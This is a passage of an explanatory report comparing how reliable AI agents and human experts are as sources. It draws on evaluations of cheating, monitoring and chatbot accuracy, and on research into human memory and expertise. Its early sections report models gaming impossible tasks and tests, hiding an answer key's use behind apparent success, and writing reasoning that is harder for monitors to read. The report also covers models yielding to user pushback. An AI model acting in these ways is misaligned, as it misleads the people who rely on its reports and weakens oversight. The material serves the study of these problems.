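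An agent can pass an impossible task only by getting around it, so these tasks are a particularly clean test for cheating. *Reward Hacking* reports that on impossible programming problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). So telling an agent not to cheat may help with one model but not another.

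### When success is only apparent

An agent can also mislead without saying anything false about its actions. For example, it can truthfully report that "all tests pass" after finding a way to make them pass without fixing the program. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability in June 2026 shows how much difference this can make.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR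 detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
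| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but accepting every apparent success gives a time horizon about 24 times as long as rejecting the cheating does. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The highest is an extrapolation, because it is far longer than the longest tasks in the test. Rejecting the cheating may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. METR judged from other test scores and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best models of the time.

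When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its informative long tasks, because it had found cheating in every usable attempt at them. Long tasks are also the ones people most want to delegate so that they can read only the result. METR adds that the wording of the task and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate would probably differ in an ordinary office.

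So the manager needs more than a log entry showing that a register request succeeded. If the agent searched for "Harlow Valve" and the register returned no match, the agent could truthfully write that its search had found no problems. She also needs to see what the agent searched for and what the register returned.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because METR had used confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the company shaped them.

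### Whether written reasoning is an accurate record

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If an agent's reasoning included "the register is down, so I'll use the directory and say I checked", the manager would know what had happened and that the agent had misreported it deliberately, which a log of actions can seldom show. But the written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer.

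There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning often helps in checking what it did. OpenAI had one model carry out tasks and a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first had done. The researchers already knew the right answers. The score counted both the cases the monitor caught and the innocent ones it cleared, so a monitor that flagged everything would do badly. Monitors that could read the first model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final answers. They also generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

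Some of these tests check whether the reasoning leaves out an influence on the answer. Researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and compare the model's answers with and without it over many runs. If the answers shift, the addition must have influenced them, and an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. In one set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, Astra's answers shifted, but the grounds in its reasoning looked independent of the change. Yet Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A reader could therefore learn something from the answer that was missing from the reasoning.

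*Section 4a* reports evidence from inside the model that Mythos Preview occasionally considered how a grader would score its work without writing this down. That fits Anthropic's earlier finding that models do much of their simple recall in processing they can't report on.

A chain of thought can also make an agent look worse than it is. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's honest attempts at programming tasks looked suspicious to the monitor because the model tried a shortcut and then undid it. The manager could make the same error if she treated every discarded idea as evidence of wrongdoing.

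OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. The company adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

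But the system card also reports a decline in tests where nobody told the model to hide anything. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty, and much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared passages of similar length. Wording played a smaller part. When Astra worked around the rules of an impossible programming task, it often described this as ordinary code reorganisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. Astra can also do many more tasks without leaving a written record of its reasoning.

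The decline makes some of Astra's other results harder to interpret. In the replayed Codex tasks, OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the model's reasoning, so part of the fall in minor flags could reflect missing clues rather than better behaviour. The search-tool result is less affected, because OpenAI could compare the final message with a fact it already knew. METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

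Punishing a model for bad reasoning could teach it to write reasoning that looks more innocent while behaving as before. METR praised OpenAI for not doing this. OpenAI is fairly confident that no such pressure caused the change in Astra, but is still looking for the cause.

OpenAI mentions an alternative called "confessions", in which a model finishes its task and then states separately which instructions it broke and which shortcuts it took. The developer rewards this statement only for its accuracy, so admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the model's reward for the task itself. An agent trained this way might still write "register checked" in its report, but the manager could read the confession beside it. To reward accurate confessions during training, the developer has to know what really happened, which again requires a log or a test with a known answer. And an agent can't confess to ignoring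 the register's error message if that message is no longer in its context.

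## How human experts remember, and how often they are wrong

The manager could have given the job to an accountant who has vetted suppliers for twenty years. Suppose she recalls that Harlow Valves dates from 1987, reads the loss in last year's accounts, makes a note and tells the manager that evening that she has checked the register. She can make a mistake at any of these steps, as the agent can. Researchers have measured how often many of the agent's failures occur, and it would be unfair to compare the agent with an imagined expert who never makes a mistake.

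### Memory as reconstruction

In *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, a survey of the US population, 47.6% of respondents agreed that once someone has formed a memory of an event, "that memory does not change". Of the 16 experts who considered the same statement, 15 disagreed and one didn't know or found it unclear.

Researchers' view of memory owes a lot to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. For his book *Remembering* (1932), he had people retell material ranging from Native American folk tales to descriptions of sporting events, each working from the previous person's version. Details dropped out, and what survived depended on what people already knew and expected. Psychologists now call memory reconstructive. Someone remembering an event builds an account from the traces that remain and from general knowledge of how such events usually go, and the result feels like plain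 recollection.

Expectations can add details as well as remove them. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people waited briefly in an office. They were likely to remember books, which offices usually contain but this one didn't, and to forget a skull that was there. In another experiment, people who heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remembered hearing that he broke it. Likewise, if the accountant sent a request to the register that morning, and such requests nearly always succeed, she may later remember a reply that never came.

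### Working out where a memory came from

Source monitoring is how people decide where a memory came from. In the framework of Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), a memory doesn't normally carry a label for its source, so people infer the source from the memory's features. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story with sounds but no pictures, and therefore attributes it to the radio rather than television. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and places than memories of imagined ones, but the two overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

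People usually make these inferences quickly and without deliberation, but they can also check a memory more slowly against other things they know. Someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, for example, may realize that the memory must be wrong because Frank was out of town that day. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people are more likely to check when a mistake would be costly, and they make more errors when they are short of time or attention. The same process produces both right and wrong attributions. False memories contain less sensory detail than true ones on average, but this difference is little help in judging whether a particular memory is false.

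*False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages* gives an idea of how often the inference fails. The researchers gave people one narrative in Russian and another in English, then asked whether various items came from the Russian one, the English one or neither. People correctly identified the source of 54% of the Russian items and 59% of the English ones. They chose the wrong narrative for 23% and 26%, respectively, and answered "neither" for the rest. Excluding the "neither" answers, they picked the right narrative about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When an item had appeared in neither narrative, they still attributed it to one of them a quarter of the time.

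People can even be wrong about what they did themselves. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* reports experiments in which participants remembered performing actions they had only watched, and watching actions they had performed. The proposed explanation is that watching and doing leave similar memories, with the same parts of the body moving in the same way. Earlier researchers found that visualising an action can also produce a false memory of performing it. So an accountant who says "I checked the register" may be wrong without lying, for instance if they planned the check carefully or watched a colleague do one. An AI agent makes a similar mistake, through a different process, when its summary turns "check the register" into "register checked".

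### Ten years after 11 September

Between 17 and 21 September 2001, researchers in several American cities asked people how they had learned of the September 11 attacks. *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) covers that survey and three follow-ups, conducted after 11 months, almost three years and almost ten years. Of the 2,117 people who completed the first survey, 202 completed all four.

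Six questions were about a person's circumstances, such as where they were, what they were doing and who they first talked to. An answer counted as consistent if it matched the one from the first week, so someone who wrote "radio" in 2001 and "television" in 2011 scored zero for that question. Five other questions were about the attack itself, and the researchers could score those against the facts. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 and shows two of the factual questions separately.

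| Time since the attack | Own circumstances (match with first account) | All facts about the attack | Where President Bush was | Which airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | – | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 11 months | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 35 months | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 119 months | about 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

In less than a year, people had changed their answers to more than two of the six personal questions on average, and after that the forgetting more or less stopped. Yet they hardly ever said that they had forgotten, which for a language model would be called abstaining. After ten years, 99.5% still answered at least five of the six questions.

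Their confidence stayed above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 throughout. In the last survey, the correlation between confidence and consistency was only 0.07. Only 92 of the 202 people answered the confidence questions that year, so a correlation as high as about 0.27 would still fit the data, but even that would make confidence a poor guide to consistency. The scores measure consistency rather than accuracy because nobody knows whether the first accounts were right. Leaving out the question about feelings raises the ten-year average slightly, to 0.65.

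Once people had changed their account of their own circumstances, they tended to repeat the new version. They were more likely to correct errors about the attack itself, and the column on President Bush suggests this was because they had public reminders of those facts, which they lacked for their own circumstances. Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which includes a long shot of Bush just after he heard the news, came out three months before the third survey. Among people who saw it, the score for his location rose from 0.59 to 0.90, and it was still 0.87 seven years later. It also rose among those who hadn't seen it, from 0.62 to 0.80, perhaps because the scene was widely discussed.

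Confidence is probably a worse guide to accuracy for memories of public shocks like this than for most other memories. Hirst and colleagues describe an earlier study by Talarico and Rubin, who asked people on 12 September 2001 about the attack and about another event in their lives from the same week. Over the following months, both memories became less consistent at similar rates, but people lost confidence only in their memory of the other event. Hirst and Phelps (2016), in *Flashbulb Memories*, likewise conclude that people forget and distort memories of this type while remaining highly confident in them. These people also weren't experts recalling something from their own field. If the accountant says she isn't sure whether she looked at last year's accounts or the year before's, her doubt is probably a useful sign that she could be wrong.

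### When an expert's judgment becomes dependable

Experts also make judgments that go beyond what they remember. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when to trust the judgments that come to experts without deliberate reasoning. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often flawed, while Klein had studied people who make good decisions under pressure, such as firefighting commanders. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed.

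They settled on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person needs enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. A burning building probably shows signs it is about to collapse, and a commander who has seen many fires can learn to recognise them. Share prices are different, because if public information showed a share was too cheap, traders would already have bid the price up. A regular environment can still involve chance. A good poker player loses many hands but still gets better at choosing bets.

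Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease and made his hunches come true. An AI agent also gets misleading feedback if the grader used to train it misses most false claims of success.

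Forecasting shows how much the environment matters. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain knows by the next day whether it rained, and after a year can see whether rain fell on about 70% of such days. Few professions, if any, offer a better chance to become well calibrated. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts who made long-term forecasts of political and economic events, whose outcomes may not be known for years. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated and experienced people predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They blame the task rather than the experts, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast so far ahead.

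A 1992 review by James Shanteau listed occupations in which researchers had found expertise, including astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and others in which experienced people performed poorly, including stockbrokers, psychiatrists and court judges. Physicians, nurses and auditors were on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Even weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. An auditor may be good with hard figures, such as what customers owe, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Their source for the auditor example is a private communication from Shanteau, so it is more an informed opinion than a finding. The manager might reasonably believe the accountant about the size of Harlow's loss and still get a second opinion on whether its directors are honest.

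An expert's certainty doesn't reliably show whether her judgment is sound. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. Three trade directories that all give the date 1987 would feel like strong confirmation, though two of them may have copied the third. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how each would turn out. He still felt this after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

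Experts can also be right without being able to explain why. Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't describe how. Researchers went through specific cases with them and identified the signs they had been using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A manager who rejected every agent that couldn't explain its answers would have to reject these nurses too.

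### How often scientists misstate their sources

A scientist citing a paper, like the accountant writing up the loss from page 14, has a named source and can reread it before writing. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 quotations with their sources. A "quotation" here means any claim with a reference attached, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

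An estimated 16.9% of quotations, meaning claims attributed to a cited source, are wrong in some way, and 8.0% are seriously wrong, usually because the source doesn't support the claim. At those rates, a paper with 40 quotations would contain about seven errors, three of them serious. In one serious case, authors wrote that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor case, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became 42 patients. About 5% of quotations are second-hand, which means they cite a review that mentions a finding instead of the study that made it. Many researchers count these as errors too, partly because a reader who follows the reference doesn't find the original claim there.

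Error rates vary widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. For 22 of the studies, they had to estimate the number of quotations from the number of references. Those studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the rest, so the true average may well be higher than 16.9%.

Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had put the total error rate at 25.4%. When they applied the newer way of counting to the same 28 older studies, they got 17.0%, so at least part of the apparent improvement came from the change in method. They found no sign of improvement since the 1980s.

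### Experts and machines on the same cases

Comparing 16.9% with the roughly 22% of AA-Omniscience questions that Claude Fable 5.1 answered wrongly would show very little about whether people are more reliable. The scientists chose their own claims and could open the source, while the benchmark mainly tests what a model can recall, on questions that someone else picked for their difficulty. A fair test would give the accountant and the agent the same suppliers, access to the register and amount of time, then count the false statements in both reports. If only one of them could use the register, the result would mostly show how much looking things up helps.

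Psychologists have been comparing experts with simple statistical formulas on the same cases since the 1950s. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of formulas. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Kahneman and Klein also summarise a review of 136 later comparisons, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the humans in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The formulas had a large advantage in diagnosing some conditions, including throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders. These results are relative, so they don't show how often physicians' diagnoses are wrong, and the formulas were often wrong too.

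Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then built a formula that imitated how they weighed the scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Each formula contained only the clinician's own approach, but unlike the clinician, it always gave the same answer for the same case.

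A language model doesn't automatically have this advantage, because its answer can change between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's did with Adam Kalai's birthday. The old studies also covered predictions and diagnoses from a fixed set of data, rather than facts someone could look up. They are therefore weak evidence for believing an agent over an accountant, though they are better evidence against assuming that the human must be the safer choice.

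### Which differences hold up

Experts in some professions recognize the limits of their field better than some AI models do, but, contrary to a common claim, this isn't a general difference between humans and machines. Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgments outside their competence and know who would be better to ask. The chatbots that the Open Data Institute tested on public services, by contrast, attempted every query. But these specialists work in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, and Kahneman and Klein give no figures for how often they refuse. A financial analyst who is skilled at judging a company's prospects may judge just as confidently whether its shares are underpriced, which is a different task. Some models also decline many questions, as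 GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA.

Experts also remember how they learned their trade. The accountant can say that she has read several hundred sets of accounts and has never dealt with a valve maker before. An agent's weights hold no such history, though its notes may record recent jobs. This history matters because Kahneman and Klein think the safe way to evaluate a judgment is to look at the environment and at the person's history of learning that environment. Knowing the history helps much less with a single fact. Johnson and Mitchell explain that when a memory lacks details of time and place, people may attribute it to general knowledge, inference or belief. If the accountant simply "knows" that Harlow dates from 1987, she may have no more idea than the agent where the date came from.

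The evidence that consequences make experts more careful is limited. Kahneman and Klein suggest that the experts Klein studied are less prone to overconfidence "perhaps in part" because overconfidence puts them at personal risk. But those experts also get clear feedback, and it is hard to separate its effect from that of personal risk. Researchers who misquote a paper probably face very minor consequences, and misquotation has stayed about as common as ever despite decades of attention in scholarly publishing. This is consistent with the idea that consequences make experts more careful, but does not prove it.

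Experts are also supposed to consult records. An agent with a working connection to the register can do that too, and the citation studies suggest that even scientists don't always report a source correctly when they have it available. Experts and agents differ more clearly in how they retain corrections. Many people who learned President Bush's whereabouts from a film still knew them seven years later. If the accountant finds out today that Harlow was founded in 1978, she has a fair chance of remembering it the next time the firm comes up. The agent's weights won't have changed, so it will probably answer 1987 again next month unless someone has saved the correction where the agent will read it.

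## How a listener can judge a source

Suppose the manager asks both the accountant and the agent about Harlow Valves. The accountant reports that the firm is sound and that last year's loss was a one-off, but the agent reports that the firm will probably run out of cash within a year. The manager can't tell from the balance sheet which of them is right, so she has to decide which source to believe.

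The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who contradict each other. Plato's Socrates had already wondered whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman thinks a layperson's trust in an expert needn't be blind, whereas Hardwig had described it as at least partly blind. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror, who didn't see the crime but can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good her eyesight is. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which proposes giving up on Goldman's question, accepts that a layperson has a better chance of judging the experts than of judging the issue, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage on the issue.

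Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about an expert. Magnus lists five methods that people use to decide whether to believe something they read online, and considers whether each works on a chatbot. The two lists overlap a good deal:

| What the listener looks at | Goldman's evidence | Magnus's methods |
|---|---|---|
| The case the source makes | Arguments | Plausible style, plausible content |
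| Who vouches for it | Appraisal by third parties | Authority |
| What might slant it | Interests and biases | – |
| How it has done before | Track record | Testing it on what one already knows |
| Whether others agree | Agreement by other experts | Consulting several sources |

Magnus concludes that most of these methods don't work on chatbots, though he doesn't claim to have proved that nobody can ever trust one. His examples come from 2023 and involve chatbots that couldn't look anything up.

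### The case a source makes

The accountant might argue that Harlow's loss came from a single pension payment. Some of her premises will be what Goldman calls exoteric, meaning they lie outside her expertise and the manager may be able to check them. One might be that the pension scheme closed, which a local newspaper may have reported. Others are esoteric, such as a claim about how accounting rules treat the payment. Even if the manager accepted every premise, she might not know how strongly they support the conclusion.

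The manager can still learn something from how the argument goes. If the accountant answers every objection and her opponent answers none of hers, Goldman counts this as some evidence that the accountant knows more, even though the manager can't judge the answers. He puts less weight on how quickly and smoothly someone replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply that way without knowing much.

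Magnus's test of style relies on a similar link. People who can write like physicists have usually picked up some physics while learning to do it. The link doesn't hold for language models, because training makes them write like experts whether or not the content is right. A fluent paragraph from the agent about Harlow's cash flow is therefore almost no evidence that it understood the accounts.

On some topics, polish may even be a bad sign. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about the news and published the results in May 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Polished answers probably make more claims,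 so they have more chances to be wrong. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, whose mistakes would affect this finding.

Arguing with a model is also a poor way to test it. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a study in which researchers at University College London and UNESCO tested 33 models on climate science, though it doesn't name the models. The researchers asked 15 of them to assess common misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change, and then disputed their answers. After several rounds, accuracy had fallen by 30–35%. In most cases the first objection, a simple "I don't think that's right," was enough. It made no difference whether the user had claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a sceptic.

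If an accountant backs down at the first objection, her manager can infer that she probably wasn't sure of her answer. The manager learns much less when an AI agent backs down, because it might have done the same when it was right. In a debate between the two, the accountant could win just by insisting, even if she was wrong.

The last test in this group is whether the content is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label in the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers use. One answer listed its namesakes as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows nothing about the thesis except its name can see that two of the three names are wrong, and might sensibly discount the rest of the answer.

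Magnus thinks the test works only in this negative direction. If a sincere person asserts something plausible and little depends on it, that can be reason enough to believe it, because people usually mark their guesses as guesses. He argues that a chatbot doesn't distinguish its guesses in this way, which is too strong a claim about newer models, some of which decline many of the questions they can't answer. But the manager still learns little by considering whether 1987 is a plausible founding year, since 1978 would be just as plausible.

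### Who vouches for it

The manager can find out whether the accountant is qualified, even if she couldn't pass the exams herself. Goldman treats a qualification as a kind of agreement among experts, because the examiners have certified that the candidate knows the methods and facts they consider basic to the field.

Magnus thinks a chatbot models only how people talk, so he concludes that it can't be an authority at all. He imagines training a language model on chess games along with everything people say about chess. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

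Magnus discusses an objection based on work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model only on written records of games of Othello, a board game. The model learned to suggest mostly legal moves, and the researchers found good evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus accepts the result but replies that a chatbot also learns from debates about the game's history and from discussions of Shakespeare's *Othello*. He argues that any model of the board it develops is only a "virtual model" inside its model of discourse, and that the other material can cause it to make mistakes.

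This reply is a large concession. If a model of the board can exist inside a model of discourse, how often the rest of the discourse interferes with it is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between chess and company law. The experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its answer from Austin to Sacramento also suggests that models use internal representations of places to work out facts about them. It doesn't show that those representations are accurate, so the dispute remains open.

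The argument is also weaker against an agent with tools. Magnus points out that finding genuine citations requires consulting the sources, which on a computer means ordinary database queries. Agents can now make those queries. They may still misreport the results, but they are no longer limited to what people have written about the subject.

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that a language model can count as a credible expert under limited conditions, but not as a credible ordinary informant, like the friend who mentions that the main road is closed. This is surprising, since people usually demand more of experts than of friends. The explanation may be that tests can establish a model's credibility in a particular field, whereas we believe a friend about the road because of what we know about people.

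An independent test is the closest thing an AI system has to a qualification. The maker's name and the model's size are poor substitutes. Computer Weekly reports that in the Open Data Institute's test on public services, smaller models often did about as well as large closed ones at lower cost. A listener should also find out who did the testing. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes its 12,542 graded responses as "expert-judged", but the grades come from software that estimates how a group of experts would judge each answer.

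A listener needn't defer completely even to a source with good credentials. Löschke (2025) argues in *Credible LLMs* that people should weigh an AI system's advice alongside their other evidence, because otherwise they lose meaningful control over the decision. If the manager has visited Harlow and seen a warehouse full of unsold valves, she should weigh that against the agent's favourable report. Löschke sets aside the debate over whether a human expert's testimony should replace the layperson's own reasons for or against a belief, as some philosophers hold.

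### Interests and biases

If the accountant also does Harlow's books, the manager has a reason to discount her favourable report. The agent has no fees to protect or friends on Harlow's board, but its report may still be biased by its developers' interests, the texts it learned from, and the pages it reads while working.

The developer's country can matter on political questions. Mehmeti (2026), in *When chatbots become 'answer engines'*, describes a 2025 study that put 100 questions to the American ChatGPT, the Chinese DeepSeek Chat and the Russian Alice, each in a fresh conversation. Many were about disputed matters such as the status of Kosovo and Crimea. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most accurate and consistent, though both made some errors. Alice did worse, and refused or evaded questions most often. With only three chatbots, the study can't show whether these differences came from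 the developer's country or the chatbot's general ability, and DeepSeek's good result is a reason not to judge a chatbot by its country alone.

In Forum AI's test, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned politically left, and Grok's mostly leaned right. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude to be even-handed and would welcome a chance to review the data. The chatbots also cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. ChatGPT did so in 51% and Grok in 44%.

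None of this helps the manager much with valve makers. The more likely source of bias in her case is Harlow's own website, which is easy to find and flattering, so she should look at which pages the agent used. Her own wishes could also bias the report. Löschke says a credible AI adviser must not tell people what they want to hear, and the climate experiment suggests that many models do this when a user pushes. If the manager writes that she hopes to sign with Harlow on Friday, she may make a favourable report more likely.

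### A good record on one topic

A listener who already knows part of a subject can test a source on that part and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, though the term here doesn't refer to the source's confidence. The method works with people because it would be a coincidence if an expert's knowledge ended exactly where the listener's does.

His James-Rudner-Douglas example shows how the method can fail with a chatbot. When he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it reasonably answered that it had no information. He then tried asking first about inductive risk, a well-known related topic in the philosophy of science, and the answer could be quite good. But when he went on to ask how inductive risk related to the thesis, ChatGPT produced several paragraphs that were often terrible. A user who had checked the answer about inductive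 risk would have trusted the chatbot more just before it began making things up. The earlier questions also made the false answer more likely, since without them ChatGPT had answered that it had no information.

The climate study found this unevenness in much newer models. The flagship models and large open ones usually got about 90% right on questions about textbook material and passages from scientific papers. On questions about how confident climate scientists are in various conclusions, the flagship models got about 78% right and the smallest open models 47%. When models had to judge whether scientific evidence supported or contradicted a claim, the best scored about 70% and the worst below 40%.

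Accuracy fell most on questions about policy. Models were right 72–89% of the time about whether a single measure, such as a ban on building nuclear power stations, would increase or reduce warming. When the question combined two measures, they did no better than chance. A policy adviser who had tested a model only on single measures would not have expected this.

A model's accuracy can depend on the format of a question as well as its subject. In its test on public services, the Open Data Institute found that models gave shorter, less accurate answers when the prompt included examples to follow. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Grok had identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv, an error nobody could have predicted by asking it about history.

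Human skill is uneven too, as with the auditors who are good with hard figures and poor at spotting fraud. But people have a rough idea of which human abilities go together. For example, an accountant who can explain how each of two debts affects a company's cash can nearly always explain how both affect it together. People are misled when they expect the same abilities to go together in models.

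These results partly support Magnus's doubt that a percentage could describe a chatbot's reliability, but the climate researchers avoided the problem by measuring each type of question separately. A record is useful to the manager if it covers questions like hers, so a score for company accounts would be more useful than a higher score for general knowledge.

She could also build her own record of the agent's accuracy, but this takes more questions than people tend to expect. If she asks for 20 founding years that she already knows, an agent that is wrong 14% of the time would still get them all right in about one of every 20 such tests. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, she would need about 300 correct answers in a row. The firms whose dates she knows are also likely to be well known, so the agent could get all of them right and still be guessing about Harlow.

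Forecasts are easier for a layperson to check. The manager can't assess the agent's reasons for predicting that Harlow will run out of cash, but in a year she will know whether it did. That will be too late for this decision, but if she keeps a list of such predictions from both the agent and the accountant, she will eventually have a good basis for choosing between them.

### Answers that change

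A source's track record is only useful if the source stays roughly the same. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the organisation put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its fact-checkers scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but doesn't give their versions.

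Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main pieces of misinformation about the more sensitive topics. The errors often involved facts that had changed. On 15 September, DeepSeek answered that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, which the government had raised to £9.95 in June 2025.

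Other answers changed from day to day. When Full Fact asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2022 on some days and 2025 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Old training data can't fully explain the errors, because the same chatbots sometimes gave the newer date.

On 4 August, Gemini wrongly gave the number of migrants who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026 as 12,210. Full Fact worked out that it had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals, which left the arrivals on 1 August in the result. A reader who checked the arithmetic would have missed the error, because the subtraction is correct.

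Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the main problem was that the chatbots sound equally confident whether an answer is correct, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet. An accountant's knowledge can be out of date too, but she would hear about a new prime minister without anyone having to update her.

Answers can also change within minutes. Researchers at Washington State University asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true or false, and repeated each question ten times in identical words. HealthDay (2026) reported that for several claims the answer was "true" five times and "false" five times. Someone who asked once about such a claim would have received a definite answer with an even chance of being wrong. HealthDay doesn't name the version of ChatGPT, so these results may not apply to a current one.

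HealthDay gave ChatGPT a "D" for a score of 60%, which the researchers calculated by correcting for guessing. ChatGPT was actually right about 80% of the time. A student who knew 60 out of 100 true-or-false answers and guessed the other 40 would get about 20 of those right by luck and score 80, so a raw score of 80% corresponds to knowing 60%. Most true-or-false tests at school don't make this correction, so a teacher would have marked the same answers as 80%.

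A model's accuracy also depends on the language of the question. The climate researchers tested their models in 12 languages besides English, and the same model gave different answers to nearly half the questions depending on the language. Accuracy fell by a few percentage points for some models and by 10 to 16 for others. A manager in Turin can't assume that a model's English score applies to the report she reads in Italian.

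### What agreement is worth

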